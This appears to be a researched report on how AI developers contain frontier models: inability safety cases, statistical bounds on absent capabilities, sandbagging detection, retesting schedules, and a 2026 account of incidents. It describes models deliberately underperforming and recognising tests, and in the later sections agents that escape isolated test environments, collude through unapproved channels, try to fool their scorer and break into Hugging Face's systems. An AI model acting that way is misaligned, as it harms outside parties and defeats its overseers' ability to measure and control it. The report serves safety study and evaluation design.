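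Much of this work can overlap or start early. UK AISI designs its tests and drafts the format of its report before it receives a model, and has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version. A developer can ask biology and cyber questions on the same day because both need the same containment. It can also prepare the imitation network while the offline tasks are running, but it should wait for the results of those tasks before letting the model use the network.

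## When a low score justifies looser containment

Suppose the new model from the forecasting example has tried all 100 cyber tasks with good tools and passed only 10. The threshold is 40%, and staff want to give the model live internet access. The low score supports their request only if the model failed because it lacks the ability. It could also have failed because the tasks tested the wrong skills, because the testers used poor prompts or tools, or because it deliberately underperformed.

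Anyone who loosens containment because of a low score is making an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for justifying the safety of advanced AI, defines this as an argument that AI systems are "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting". The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers argue in writing why a substantially more capable model is safe to use internally, which would let other people check each premise.

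### The argument, premise by premise

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument about cyberattacks. They wrote it for release decisions, but a developer can adapt it to a decision about internet access:

1. The developer has identified the ways the model could do serious harm with the new access.
2. The test tasks need the same skills as those harms.
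3. The testers drew out nearly everything the model can do.
4. The model was trying.
5. The score is far enough below the threshold to cover errors in the test and any growth before the next one.

If all five are true, the developer can conclude that the model is unable to do serious harm with the new access.

For the first premise, Goemans and colleagues describe each threat as a combination of an attacker, a kind of attack and a target, such as a person without technical skills who uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure. They test only the easiest threats, because a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a harder one. This saves a lot of work but isn't entirely safe. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones. For a containment decision,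 the developer also has to add cases where the attacker may be an employee or the model itself.

No test can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring and a commitment to revise the argument if a new kind of attack appears. A developer who loosens containment therefore needs a quick way to tighten it again.

The second premise is that the tasks match the threats. Experts can judge this, or people of known skill can try the tasks for comparison. In the template, the developer must show that the model doesn't enable a novice to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The test conditions must also match the access staff are asking for, or the developer must correct for the difference.

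The third premise fails most often. A developer can never try every prompt, tool and training method, and a better one may appear after the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore lists as a fundamental limit of evaluations that they cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. Ordinary examples of tests understating a model's capabilities are easy to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software faults, for instance, jumped when it had better tools. Examples of models deliberately underperforming come mostly from experiments that researchers designed to produce the behaviour.

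A single weak premise can undermine the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a seven-part fragment of the cyber template, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each part. This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could lower the required confidence.

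On the same assumptions, a developer that is 99% confident in four of the five premises above but only 80% confident in its elicitation would be about 77% confident in the conclusion. Becoming certain of the other four premises would raise that only to 80%, while becoming 95% confident in the elicitation would raise it to 91%.

### What zero successes prove

Testers may try a dangerous task 60 times without a single success. The model's true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

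p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 60 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 4.9%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the general form of this exact bound. The rule of three approximates it as 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 5%. Doctors have used such bounds for decades to estimate the risk of complications they have not yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero events do not mean zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

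A model in internal use may get many chances, so even a 5% success rate can matter. In 100 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The testers haven't shown that the rate is as high as 5%, but they can't exclude it. The table shows how many clean attempts they would need to exclude lower rates.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
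|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble the ones the model will make later. Sixty attempts might be six tasks with ten tries each, and a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers count in different ways. Anthropic counted tasks in one result, with 30 attempts at each, while in a Gemini report the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on difficulty. Neither count can go directly into the formula. A reported 0% can't be interpreted without the number of trials.

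Testing for several dangers adds another source of error. If a developer calculates a 95% bound for each of ten abilities, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 50%. The developer can compensate by allowing each bound only a 0.5% chance of error, but 60 attempts without a success then give a bound of 8.5% instead of 4.9%. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi worked out such corrections, applied their methods to published results, and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous ability had too little statistical power to support the policy claims made alongside them.

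Running more attempts is not always the best remedy. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much more likely a clean result is from an acceptable model than from a dangerous one. If a dangerous model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model once in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds that the tested model is dangerous by only 23%.

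Kaur compares this with a hypothetical expert procedure that draws out the harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean result from that procedure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were, and the automated test would need about 4,400 prompts to match it. A developer with a spare week may therefore learn more from a skilled tester than from thousands of extra automated runs. Neither method helps much if the model detects the test and deliberately fails it, because it could fail all 5,840 attempts for the same reason.

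### Experiments on hidden ability

To find out whether testers can recover an ability that a model is hiding, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, in which case they performed at their full ability. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without the password on tasks that included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

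On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, including some locked with a different password. But demonstrations from a weak model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. This seriously limits fine-tuning as a test for dangerous capabilities, because there may be no good demonstrations of a task that the model can do and people can't. Reinforcement learning often worked without good demonstrations if the researchers could recognise a good answer when the model produced one.

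Fine-tuning also worked best in *The Elicitation Game*, which included a second kind of model, called circuit-broken, in which training disrupts the internal activity behind the hidden ability. The researchers in these experiments knew that the models had hidden abilities, whereas a developer's model may simply be weak.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this harder problem at UK AISI in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag, though two had distracting habits such as switching languages while reasoning. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using detectors that read the models' internal activity.

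The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only one that should be deployed. One of the honest models, Yew, was small, but the red team had padded it to look larger. The blue team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, partly because it expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size. The rules of the game may also have encouraged extreme estimates. A developer whose model scores well below forecast could likewise mistake a weak model for one that is sandbagging.

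In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on one correct solution to a test task, and Cedar's scores rose so much that the team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, and it ran out of time to try the method on Oak's cyber tasks. Later analysis showed that the method would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points. The method also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions.

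False alarms like these make it harder to prove that a model is sandbagging, but they matter less for containment. An honest model that improves greatly after one demonstration was closer to the threshold than its first score suggested, so the developer should use the higher score unless the demonstration gave away the answer. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one example, for instance, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

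Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term way to remove possible sandbagging, and developers should do it routinely before loosening containment. But they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) later supported this warning in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where they built test models that resisted prompting and, in part, further training.

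Another approach is to switch off parts of the model that may be involved in hiding its ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models instructed either to answer honestly or to get questions wrong. The study targeted attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of a text, and selected those whose links to related heads weakened most during sandbagging. In all 16 combinations of model and method, switching off these heads recovered more of the hidden performance, on average, than switching off comparable random ones. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. But selecting the heads required comparing honest and dishonest runs of the same model, and a developer testing a model that hides its ability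 may have no honest run to compare.

### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model recognised the test.

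A model can recognise a test without failing it on purpose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies that disagree about how much recognition affects behaviour. In one, changing a model's awareness of being tested altered its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. Most of this research concerns whether models behave well, and a model might behave better in a test while still solving every problem it can. For an inability argument, the developer needs to know whether recognising a test lowers the model's score.

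The evidence is clearer that models can lower their scores when asked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a general knowledge test and then told the models to aim for particular lower scores. Models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more susceptible to these instructions. The fourth premise may therefore become harder to defend as models improve, even if no model has yet chosen to hide a dangerous ability from its developer.

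Psychologists can detect people who fake an impairment by looking for scores below chance, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) applies the idea to AI. Someone who guesses on four-choice questions should get about 25% right. A guesser would score 12 or fewer out of 100 only about once in 1,000 tries, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. The check can catch crude sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but a score at or above chance doesn't rule it out. In an earlier trial, Llama-3-8B followed an instruction to underperform by favouring certain answer positions, which can leave the score close to chance.

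A developer can also check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is holding back. However, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening in frontier models.

### How much margin to leave

The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach a threshold. Near the threshold, small doubts about the tasks, the elicitation or the threshold itself could change the decision. The safety margin has to cover these doubts as well as any growth in capability before the next test.

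For the invented cyber tasks, the developer can start with the measured score and add an allowance for each source of error. The table shows this calculation for a model that passes 10 of the 100 tasks and one that passes 20. The developer takes the 95% upper bound on the score, then adds 0.66 to its log-odds for elicitation the testers may have missed, which is equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. The developer then adds another 0.29 for a doubling of effective compute before the next test.

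| | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 10% | 20% |
| With sampling error | 16% | 28% |
| With missed elicitation | 28% | 43% |
| With growth before the next test | 34% | 50% |

With the allowances added, the weaker model stays below the 40% threshold, so its score could support looser containment if the other premises hold. The stronger model exceeds the threshold, although it passed only half as many tasks as the threshold requires. Adding pessimistic allowances together is cautious, and a developer with good records of its past errors could use smaller ones. The developer should choose the allowances before seeing the score, since almost any result can look safe if they are chosen afterward.

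### Rules for inconclusive results

The score of 20% does not establish whether the model is dangerous. A developer needs a rule for handling inconclusive scores before the tests begin.

A developer can keep the stricter level until it has ruled out the danger, which is close to how Anthropic handled Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards provisionally. This rule protects best against a missed ability. When it errs, it usually leaves harmless models under heavy restrictions, possibly forever, because no finite number of tests can prove that an ability is absent. It can also encourage weak testing, because staff who want looser containment benefit from a low score. A separate team should therefore do the elicitation, and its job should be to get the highest score it can.

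A fixed period, such as three months at the strict level, is easier to plan around and guarantees an end to the restrictions, but time alone is poor evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and a 10% chance that a dangerous model would reveal itself during three months of strict containment. If nothing happens, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 9%. A developer that loosens containment at that point has learned little about the model, and it may have chosen the length of the period to suit its release schedule.

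The remaining option is to let a named official decide. That person can weigh evidence that no formula covers, and everyone knows who is responsible. However, the official will hear every day about the problems that delay causes and may hear nothing about an unlikely breach until it happens. Similar models could also be treated differently depending on who is in charge or how recently something went wrong.

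A developer can limit the errors of these rules by combining them. The strict level stays in place by default, the developer reviews it on a fixed date, and the official can loosen containment only by stating in writing which premise now has better support. The official should not be responsible for the model's release date.

Critics doubt that any rule based on ruling out danger will stay useful for long. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicts that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". If he is right, developers will soon be unable to rule out danger for any frontier model. The rule would then no longer help them decide which models need the strictest containment, and all of them would stay under it by default. This has already begun in cybersecurity, where OpenAI could not rule out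 in August 2026 that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold.

The alternative is to argue that the model can't do harm given the safeguards around it, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument. This still requires evidence about what the model can't do, but the claim is narrower and easier to test. A developer may be unable to show that a model can't attack a company network, but still be able to test whether it can get past a particular boundary. The developer could use those results to distinguish between two models that both count as dangerous. The results would support looser limits only where the boundary stays in place, so they couldn't justify giving either model open access to the internet.

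## Testing again while the model is still being trained

The weaker model in the last example passed 10 of the 100 cyber tasks, and its score stayed below the 40% threshold even after the developer added allowances for error. One of those allowances covered a doubling of effective compute. Once further training has doubled effective compute, the score no longer supports looser containment, and the developer needs a new score.

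### How a cleared model changes

Reinforcement learning can quickly make a test result out of date. A developer may find that a checkpoint is weak at a task and then spend weeks training it on similar tasks. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It noted that tasks with easily verified answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Many hacking exercises are easy to verify because the model either finds the hidden data or doesn't. Cyber ability may therefore grow faster during this stage than, say, skill at planning laboratory work.

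A model can also become more capable while its weights stay the same, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it had better tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that better tools or new methods of attack may require stronger safeguards even if the model hasn't changed. A developer should therefore treat a new tool, a longer time limit or wider access as a reason to test again, even if no test is due.

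### Choosing a trigger

Developers have often scheduled a new test each time effective compute grows by a set multiple. A run that speeds up then gets its next test sooner, but the tests are unevenly spaced in time. In a 90-day pretraining run at a constant pace, a test at every doubling could fall on days 11, 22, 45 and 90, with none between day 45 and the end of the run. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase, the last gap runs from day 22 to day 90.

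Compute is an even worse guide during reinforcement learning. If this stage uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, total compute rises by only 10%, but the model may have learned to do tasks it used to fail. Effective compute is supposed to adjust for better methods, but the developer may have to test the model to find out how large the adjustment should be.

A time limit doesn't require such an estimate, and an auditor can check it using only dates. But in three months a developer might complete an entire reinforcement learning run or do almost no training.

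A jump in a model's score on a cheap automated test is a more direct sign that the model has improved, as long as the test measures the right ability. Virology questions, for example, would have given little warning of Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws. A test also stops being useful as a trigger once the model passes nearly every task.

Perplexity may take the fewest resources to measure. It is another way to express the loss from the forecasting section. If L is the loss in natural-log units, perplexity is eᴸ, so a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7. Measuring it requires no tools or internet access. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold, but did not specify the threshold. The other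 tests are essential because models with the same loss can differ in ability.

Fixed checkpoints, such as the end of pretraining and the midpoint of reinforcement learning, are the easiest to plan for because testers can prepare in advance and know which version they will receive. But a model may improve a great deal between two checkpoints, or the developer may extend the run past the last one. It is safer to use several triggers and run the full test when the first one occurs.

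### The intervals companies have written down

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations at least every time effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy used a quick preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. It required the comprehensive assessment after either an improvement on automated tests in risky areas equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation. The fourfold threshold was based on test results, so a model could reach it through reinforcement learning that didn't use much compute. The comprehensive assessment included an informal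 forecast of whether the model would cross a capability threshold before the next round of tests.

The compute figures matter in the invented cyber example. The weaker model's score was 28% after allowances for sampling error and missed elicitation. The table adds the growth that each company's compute trigger would have allowed before the next test.

| Early framework | Growth in effective compute before a new test | Score to plan for |
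|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | 2 times | 34% |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4 times | 40% |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 44% |

This model's score is low enough that a developer could justify looser containment if it planned to test again after a doubling, but not if it planned to wait for either of the longer intervals.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. By February 2025 Google DeepMind had replaced its numbers with a promise to evaluate its most powerful models regularly and to test further after a large advance. Anthropic introduced three new versions of its policy between late April and early July 2026. The current one, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. An auditor who relies on a six-month interval should therefore check that it is still in the policy when the six months end. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments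 in revisions without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this apart from reasonable adaptation unless the company explains its changes.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has required its expanded monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. When it decided that Astra might have critical cyber ability, it extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools. This monitoring may catch a dangerous action between tests, but it doesn't measure how much the model could do if it tried.

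### How much growth to allow for

A developer that tests on a calendar needs to know how much a model could improve before the next date. METR measures progress with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR estimated that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

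G = 2^(t/3.6)

Suppose a developer measures a model's horizon at 15 hours and has set a capability threshold of 40 hours, an illustrative figure.

| Months until the next test | Growth | Horizon by then | Highest measurement, in whole hours, that would stay below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 18 hours | 32 hours |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 27 hours | 22 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 48 hours | 12 hours |

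The model would cross the threshold after about 5.1 months. A test at six months would come nearly a month after the crossing, while at three months the model would still be well below the threshold. Under the resulting rule in the last column, a model measured at 15 hours can wait three months for its next test but not six.

The measurement may be a larger source of error than the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-examined the human working times on which the horizons depend, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% shorter doubling time would bring the model to 54 hours after six months instead of 48, which makes little difference to the decision.

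The horizons were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised them by 28% to 47%. A 47% increase would put the 15-hour model's true horizon at 22 hours now and 39 hours by the three-month test, leaving almost no margin. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, the model would already be at 34.5 hours and would cross the threshold in just over three weeks.

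How much this matters depends on how the 40-hour figure was chosen. If the developer chose it by comparing the model with earlier ones measured in the same way, much of a systematic error would affect both numbers and cancel out. It would not cancel out if security experts chose the figure because an attack takes a skilled person about 40 hours. ErnestScribbler also described a bias that could not be tested with the available data. If stronger people worked on METR's harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too.

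METR's trend compares successive public models, which may differ in size, data and training method, so it only approximates growth within one training run. That growth could slow down near the end of the run or speed up during reinforcement learning. The developer should replace METR's trend with measurements of its own checkpoints as soon as it has enough of them. For example, if the horizon rises from 12 to 15 hours in a month, it is doubling about every 3.1 months and would reach 29 hours at a test three months later. Two checkpoints give a rough estimate at best, so the developer should keep using METR's rate if its own figure is slower.

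Another reason for a margin, according to Stelling and colleagues, is that dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. A smooth growth curve can't account for a sudden improvement, so a developer also needs a way to notice one between scheduled tests.

### Safety documents for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety document for any frontier reinforcement learning run to continue, and it hopes the document will eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about whether a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. A case for a training run is harder to make because it has to cover versions of the model that don't exist yet.

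According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report, the document would explain how the developer reviews its training data and repairs tasks in which a model can earn a high score by cheating. It would also cover the security of the test environments and the infrastructure that runs them, tamper-proof records of what the model did, and monitoring designed to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically.

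Someone outside the training team would look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissent report, and the team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the document, and any one of them could veto the run. A new problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, would trigger a plan to pause all related runs.

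IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, such as generating training data or grading another model's work. A problem in one model could have spread to a second model that had already passed its tests, and the developer would then have to test the second model again.

OpenAI calls these points initial guidelines and is still writing the framework that would codify them. As 卜 describes them, they require a deadline for answering alerts but don't specify its length, how often a developer must renew the document during a long run, or how strong the evidence must be. A developer could settle when to renew by writing an expiry condition into each document. In the time-horizon example, the argument could lapse after three months or when the measured horizon reached 27 hours, whichever came first.

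The standard of evidence is a harder problem. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. With no agreed standard and strong pressure to continue, reviewers would probably approve dangerous models. Westover was mainly criticising plans for outside auditors to review a model before deployment, and also objected that such reviews might come too late. OpenAI's proposal partly answers the objection about timing by requiring a review during training. But the company's own leaders would hold the veto, and commercial pressure could affect them more than it would affect outsiders. The dissent report is a useful protection only if its writer can disagree without damaging their career.

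### Pausing the run or testing a copy

Pausing training for every test delays the model's completion. A two-week pause, like the one OpenAI made in 2026, lengthens a 90-day run by about 16%. The developer can use the chips for other work in the meantime, but staff may have to wait, and a competitor may release its model first.

The developer can avoid most of this delay by saving a checkpoint and testing the copy while training continues, but the results will then describe an older version of the model. The full sequence of tests would take 11 weeks if the developer ran the stages one after another. At METR's rate, the model with the 15-hour horizon would have reached about 24 hours by the time the testers reported. If the developer then waited three months after the report to test again, the horizon would be about 43 hours, already over the threshold. The three-month interval should therefore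 start on the day the developer saves the checkpoint.

If a developer keeps training a model while it is being tested, containment also has to be strong enough for the model that training might produce. A developer that already has the strictest level in place can usually continue training during the test. One with weaker containment should pause training if the model could cross the threshold before the results arrive, so spending on containment early can save time later.

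Full tests are too slow to run on every checkpoint, so a developer can run quicker ones continuously and start a fuller test when scores rise past an alert level. OpenAI's monitoring handles suspicious activity in a similar way. The alert level has to be low enough that the fuller test can finish before the model crosses the threshold. In the time-horizon example, if the fuller test takes a month, an alert at 32 hours would leave almost no time after the test before the model crosses the threshold, while an alert at 20 hours would leave about two and a half months.

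Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 30 weekly checkpoints, the chance of at least one is about 79%. Requiring two alarms in a row lowers that to about 7%, assuming the errors are independent. The model's capabilities would grow by about 5% during the extra week at METR's rate, so waiting is worthwhile unless the first alarm is so large that the developer should act at once.

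A model may do better on the smaller test without becoming more dangerous, because it saw similar tasks in training. Missed alarms are more serious. The model may improve at something the test doesn't measure, or it may deliberately underperform. Westover warns that if a bad result can halt development, companies have a reason to avoid running models on tasks where the models might misbehave, including cyber evaluations. A developer can limit these problems by giving a separate team control of the tests and by running the full test on schedule even when the smaller ones show no change.

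## What went wrong, and what went differently, in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide how to contain two unusually capable models. It kept testing one, an internal research model, despite several warnings, and agents running on that model broke into Hugging Face's systems. It tightened containment for the other, Astra, before it knew how capable the model was. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests.

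### The Hugging Face incident

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability, according to its technical report on the incident (2026). It contained the models mainly with isolated virtual computers, which had no direct internet access but could reach some shared services inside the company.

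On 8 July, agents working on these tasks began reaching the internet without permission. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The research model did most of this, and Sol played a smaller part. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later sent three researchers to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

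The agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using an unapproved message channel, and agents using the internet without permission | Research continued |
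| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found unauthorised administrator access to an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about | Cyber tests resumed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests |
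| 25 July | The investigation was under way | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

### Why monitoring did not cover the tests

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work but did not run on these tests. The company's reason, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), was that it had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning because those could combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

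These tests combined a very capable model with reduced safeguards, so little else would stop the agents if the isolation failed. But OpenAI may have assumed that a test in an isolated environment needed less monitoring.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That would have been plenty of time to stop the tests. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. Küsters also points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in one record is easier than raising useful alerts across millions of them.

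### How OpenAI had judged the model's ability

OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, which it had rated one level below Critical for cyber ability. The description doesn't mention any forecast, made before the tests, of the research model's own hacking ability. ExploitGym was meant to measure that ability, so OpenAI chose the containment before it had the result.

Scale would have been a poor guide anyway. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at difficult tasks and to work with other agents. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to join the unapproved message board. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. A forecast based on how well one copy of Sol performed would have missed all of this.

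In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the computer engineer Daniel Alabi argues that OpenAI relied on a static assessment made at the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the model each time it gained a new ability. Alabi was speaking only three days after OpenAI disclosed its role and had no inside account of its procedures, but the events of early July support his argument. On 5 July responders learned that something in the research environment could gain administrator access to an internal service, which was effectively a worrying capability result. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing two days later. It should also have asked whether the containment still suited the model.

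### Why the June alert did not stop the test

The technical report gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice on 27 June. They had identified the test and knew that its agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network. But the leaders who handled the alert of 5 July were still unaware of the messages' significance, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

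Two employees had also given OpenAI executives a more general warning, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). They were worried about inadequate monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. The exchange suggests that staff who wanted to stop a test would have faced pressure to keep to a schedule, but it doesn't explain the decision of 27 June, which other people made months later.

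*Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the known escapes to one cluster of activity in May and June, involving a few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI has since dropped. That may be true of the summer incidents, but OpenAI had another failure in September under new procedures.

Outsiders can't yet determine how OpenAI made these decisions. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's response. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found these limits even more alarming than the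 attack.

### Astra

OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. In early August, the first tests of the model showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On 6 August, after also considering expert assessments, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level, which covers models able to attack many well-defended systems without human guidance. It announced this the next day, along with stricter controls and a pause in any Astra work that did not yet meet them.

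OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September, 26 days after its first conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the additional evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws in real software. Astra did far better on it than Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

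Astra was therefore finding new ways to attack real software during the tests that established its capability level. If OpenAI had waited until it was certain of that level before tightening its controls, it would have run the most dangerous tests under the earlier, weaker ones.

The company's caution delayed training, although this delay is hard to separate from the one caused by the Hugging Face incident. The two-week training pause after that incident also covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back one large run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. Restarting it before the announcement was reasonable, because OpenAI had been waiting for a safer environment and the restart did not depend on Astra getting a low score.

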